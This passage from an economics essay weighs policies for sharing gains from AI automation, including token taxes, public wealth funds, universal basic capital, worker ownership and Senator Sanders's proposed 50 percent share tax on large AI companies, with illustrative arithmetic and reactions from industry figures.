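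A tax on automation requires a definition of automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, cites scholars who doubt that anyone can write a workable definition. A broad one could cover spreadsheets, which replace some bookkeeping, and dishwashers, which replace some kitchen work. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would be easier to measure, but a company could reduce its bill by redesigning its models to use fewer, longer tokens.

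Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when the buyer is the final consumer. A family would pay the tax on an AI tutor, but an insurer that uses AI to process claims would not. Taxing the insurer would raise the cost of producing insurance and might discourage useful investment. Their tax therefore wouldn't penalize a company for replacing its staff with AI, as many supporters of a token tax want it to.

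The case for taxing labor and machines equally is stronger. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labor at 25 percent or more but equipment and software at only about 5 percent. An employer can therefore save money by buying a machine that does the work slightly worse than a person. Narrowing the gap would reduce the tax incentive for this kind of automation without requiring lawmakers to define a robot.

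*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that taxing AI separately from other capital becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. That may happen soon, but the threshold would be hard to use as a rule because a government can't easily observe whether workers are considering a switch.

Korinek and Lockwood would favor taxing AI directly if autonomous systems came to produce most of the economy's output and use much of it themselves. Taxing what people buy would then miss most of the economy. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting a growing forest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best policy is an annual tax on the systems' capital, set at the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent.

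### A fund owned by the public

Through a public wealth fund, the government would hold shares on everyone's behalf and pay out some of the return. Suppose American shares are worth $70 trillion, roughly their value at the end of 2025, and a fund owns 10 percent of them, or $7 trillion. A 4 percent return would give it $280 billion a year to distribute, or $1,037 for each of 270 million adults.

| Share of the stock market the fund owns | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per adult |
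|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7 trillion | $1,037 |
| 50% | $35 trillion | $5,185 |
| 100% | $70 trillion | $10,370 |

A fund that owned a tenth of the market would therefore pay about $86 a month. A UBI of $1,000 a month would take $81 trillion at this return, more than the whole market is worth. Payments would grow with share prices and profits, so the fund would pay well if profits soared, as Hinton predicts. If AI profits fell short of investors' expectations, payments would shrink, but fewer people would probably need them to replace their wages.

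Norway's fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each resident. Norway built it by taxing oil companies' profits heavily and saving the money for decades. A government that starts later has to acquire shares some other way. If the United States borrowed $7 trillion at 4 percent to buy them, interest would use up the entire payout. It could instead require or persuade companies to hand over shares, but either way existing shareholders would bear the cost. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

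The main weakness of a public fund is political, because a government can cut its payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor roughly halved it to close a state budget deficit. A fund can also give the public a financial interest in layoffs. If a company it partly owns raises its profits by dismissing 5,000 people, everyone else's payment goes up slightly. Norway's fund avoids some of this conflict because it invests abroad.

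### Shares for each person

*Universal basic capital* gives the assets to individuals, which makes the payment harder for a later government to cut. Korinek and Lockwood list it, along with public funds, among the steps to take early. Both policies work like insurance, since people who already own shares will gain if AI makes those shares valuable, and nobody has to predict whether it will.

The US government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 through 2028. If the money grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes making the program permanent, gradually extending it to all working-age adults, and allowing the accounts to receive shares in AI companies. Anthropic concedes that such accounts grow too slowly to make up for jobs lost in the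 near future.

Shared ownership may also not last if people can sell their stakes. In the early 1990s, Russia's government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few investors ended up controlling much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people would then own something they couldn't use in an emergency. Anthropic suggests letting people withdraw money to retrain or relocate, which seems a reasonable compromise.

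### Giving workers a stake or a say

Workers could also own shares in the firm that employs them. In the earlier example, a firm that rented AI and kept its prices the same raised its profit from 15 to 35, while its workers lost 30 in pay. If the workers had owned half the firm, their share of the extra profit would have been 10. But if a single AI supplier took the savings, the firm's profit stayed at 15, and the workers would have gained nothing from their shares. Call-center workers might do better with shares in the companies selling the AI. Owning part of one's employer is also risky, because a worker can lose their job and savings at the same time.

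Stronger bargaining rights would give workers some control without ownership. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI. The writers had leverage because studios still needed them for new scripts. A union whose members AI could replace immediately would have much less, and unions can do little for graduates without jobs.

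Germany requires some companies to give workers seats on their boards. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) compared firms founded just before and just after a 1994 reform that ended this requirement for new firms. Firms that had to give workers a third of the seats invested more but paid about the same wages. This should reassure investors, but it suggests that a minority of board seats may do little to divide profits more evenly.

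### Leaders who would keep private ownership

Several industry leaders accept much of Hinton's forecast and would mostly leave AI companies with their current owners. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei worries about an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he would consider income support such as a universal basic income, which the government could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

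Anthropic's framework ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, the company proposes capital accounts, wage insurance and tax credits for companies that retrain and keep their staff. At around 10 percent, it would add longer unemployment benefits and aid for the hardest-hit industries. If unemployment passes its historical peaks, the options include taxes on AI use, public wealth funds and worker shareholding, but Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate" for any of them. Unemployment is at 4.0 percent, and the measures that would hurt AI companies' owners most are still topics for research.

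The framework also supports government rules on the pace of layoffs if the economy can't adapt. It argues that these rules would have to apply to every firm, because one that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others. Hinton makes the same argument about competitive pressure, and the company behind the framework is under that pressure itself.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announces $350 million for economic policy research and for fellowships, an amount the company now takes in as revenue in about two days. Amodei has also written that all of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That commitment is much larger, but the founders will decide where the money goes.

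OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, suggests higher taxes on "capital gains at the top", on corporate income and perhaps on automated labor (Fortune, 2026). It also proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in firms that use AI. The only suggestion Moneywise quotes about how to finance the fund is that governments and the industry work it out together. OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000.

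Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* calls these ideas a solid foundation but notes that OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, needs the economy to adopt AI widely. A small public stake would help adoption, since voters who own AI shares have a reason to oppose rules that lower the shares' value. Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. A fund that owned shares in every industry would be safer, though it would gain less if AI companies captured most of the profits.

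Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, thinks AI could automate 80 percent of current jobs by 2030 and expects income to shift heavily from labor to capital. "Capitalism was about economic efficiency," he told Fortune (2026), adding that extreme abundance could remove the need for it. He has suggested ending federal income tax for Americans who earn under $100,000. This would save a single person earning $40,000 about $2,600 a year, but nothing for someone who had lost their job.

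Elon Musk has made the most ambitious and least detailed proposal. He expects AI to take all jobs and a "universal high income" to give everyone access to plentiful goods and services. Rogelberg reports that Musk said at a 2024 conference that "the question will really be one of meaning", but Musk doesn't appear to have named a tax or a fund that would provide the income. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted to give him shares that could be worth about $1 trillion if the company meets its targets. If his forecast is right, that award would further concentrate the gains from automation.

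### Half of every large AI company

On June 18, 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would place a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A company with 100 million shares could comply by issuing another 100 million to a public fund, which would leave its existing shareholders with half of the company.

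Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent dividend would pay every American, children included, more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. But the fund would own only half the shares, and the other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Anthropic had an operating loss in its latest quarter, and analysts don't expect OpenAI to make a profit for years. The fund might have to sell shares to keep up its payments, which would shrink the public's stake.

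The announcement also promises that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. But if share prices halved, the fund would be worth $3.5 trillion and could pay each person only about $500.

Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. The government would also have equal representation on each board, according to *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Sanders's office. Of the proposals here, this one would do the most to change why companies replace workers, because the commission could vote against a layoff that a competitor would carry out. The public would then have to accept lower dividends, and the company might lose customers.

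Kimball (2026) objects in the Washington Examiner article *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would gain both control of the industry and a reason never to let it fail. The second point is strong, because a government that owned half of OpenAI and sent voters checks from its profits would find it hard to fine the company, break it up or approve a cheaper rival. Hinton wants a regulator willing to keep dangerous models off the market, but that regulator would work for one of the companies' main shareholders.

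In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders says that Sam Altman "was not enthusiastic" about the idea when they met. OpenAI had proposed a public fund two months earlier, so the dispute is mainly about how much the public should own and whether its shares should carry votes. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater also supports public ownership, along with a tax on AI.

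Congress has not passed the bill. President Trump has talked about AI companies "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune (2026), and his administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. So Republicans in Washington don't reject public shareholding on principle. The Intel shares pay no dividend, though, and the government agreed to vote them with the company's board on most matters.

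### Would investors leave?

The usual objection to all these taxes is that capital will go elsewhere. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that capital moves far more easily than labor, so taxing it would often require countries to cooperate, which they have struggled to do. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax large companies' profits at 15 percent or more, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from the main rules.

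The objection is stronger for some taxes than for others. A tax on AI services sold to consumers applies where the customer lives, so a company can't avoid it by moving its headquarters abroad. American citizens also remain subject to federal income tax if they move abroad. In *Taxing Top Wealth* (2024), Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues found that adding one percentage point to the top wealth tax rate in Scandinavia reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 percent. But those were taxes on people, and a company choosing a site for a data center may be much more willing to go elsewhere.

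States are more exposed than countries to billionaires moving away to avoid a tax. California's Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, proposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the fortunes of billionaires who had lived there on January 1. Using a past date stops people from avoiding the tax by moving after the vote, though some left before January 1. Resilience's *California’s AI boom has made billionaires richer* (2026) reported that technology billionaires were spending millions to oppose the measure. Their political spending may be a bigger obstacle to such taxes than their departure.

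The better objection to the Sanders bill is that it would slow investment. A one-time tax can't discourage investments that people have already made, but Newsday reports that this one would also apply to any new company that reached the sales threshold. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a startup that has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $20 billion. Their expected return is $2 billion. If the public gets half of the company when it succeeds, that falls to $1 billion, and the investors would do better to leave their money in the bank. A fund that bought new shares at the market price would avoid this problem, but taxpayers would have to pay for the shares.

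Some supporters would also welcome a slowdown. Sanders says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". If AI replaces people faster than they can find other work, slower investment gives them more time. But it would hurt people who are waiting for what AI might provide, such as patients who need a drug not yet developed.
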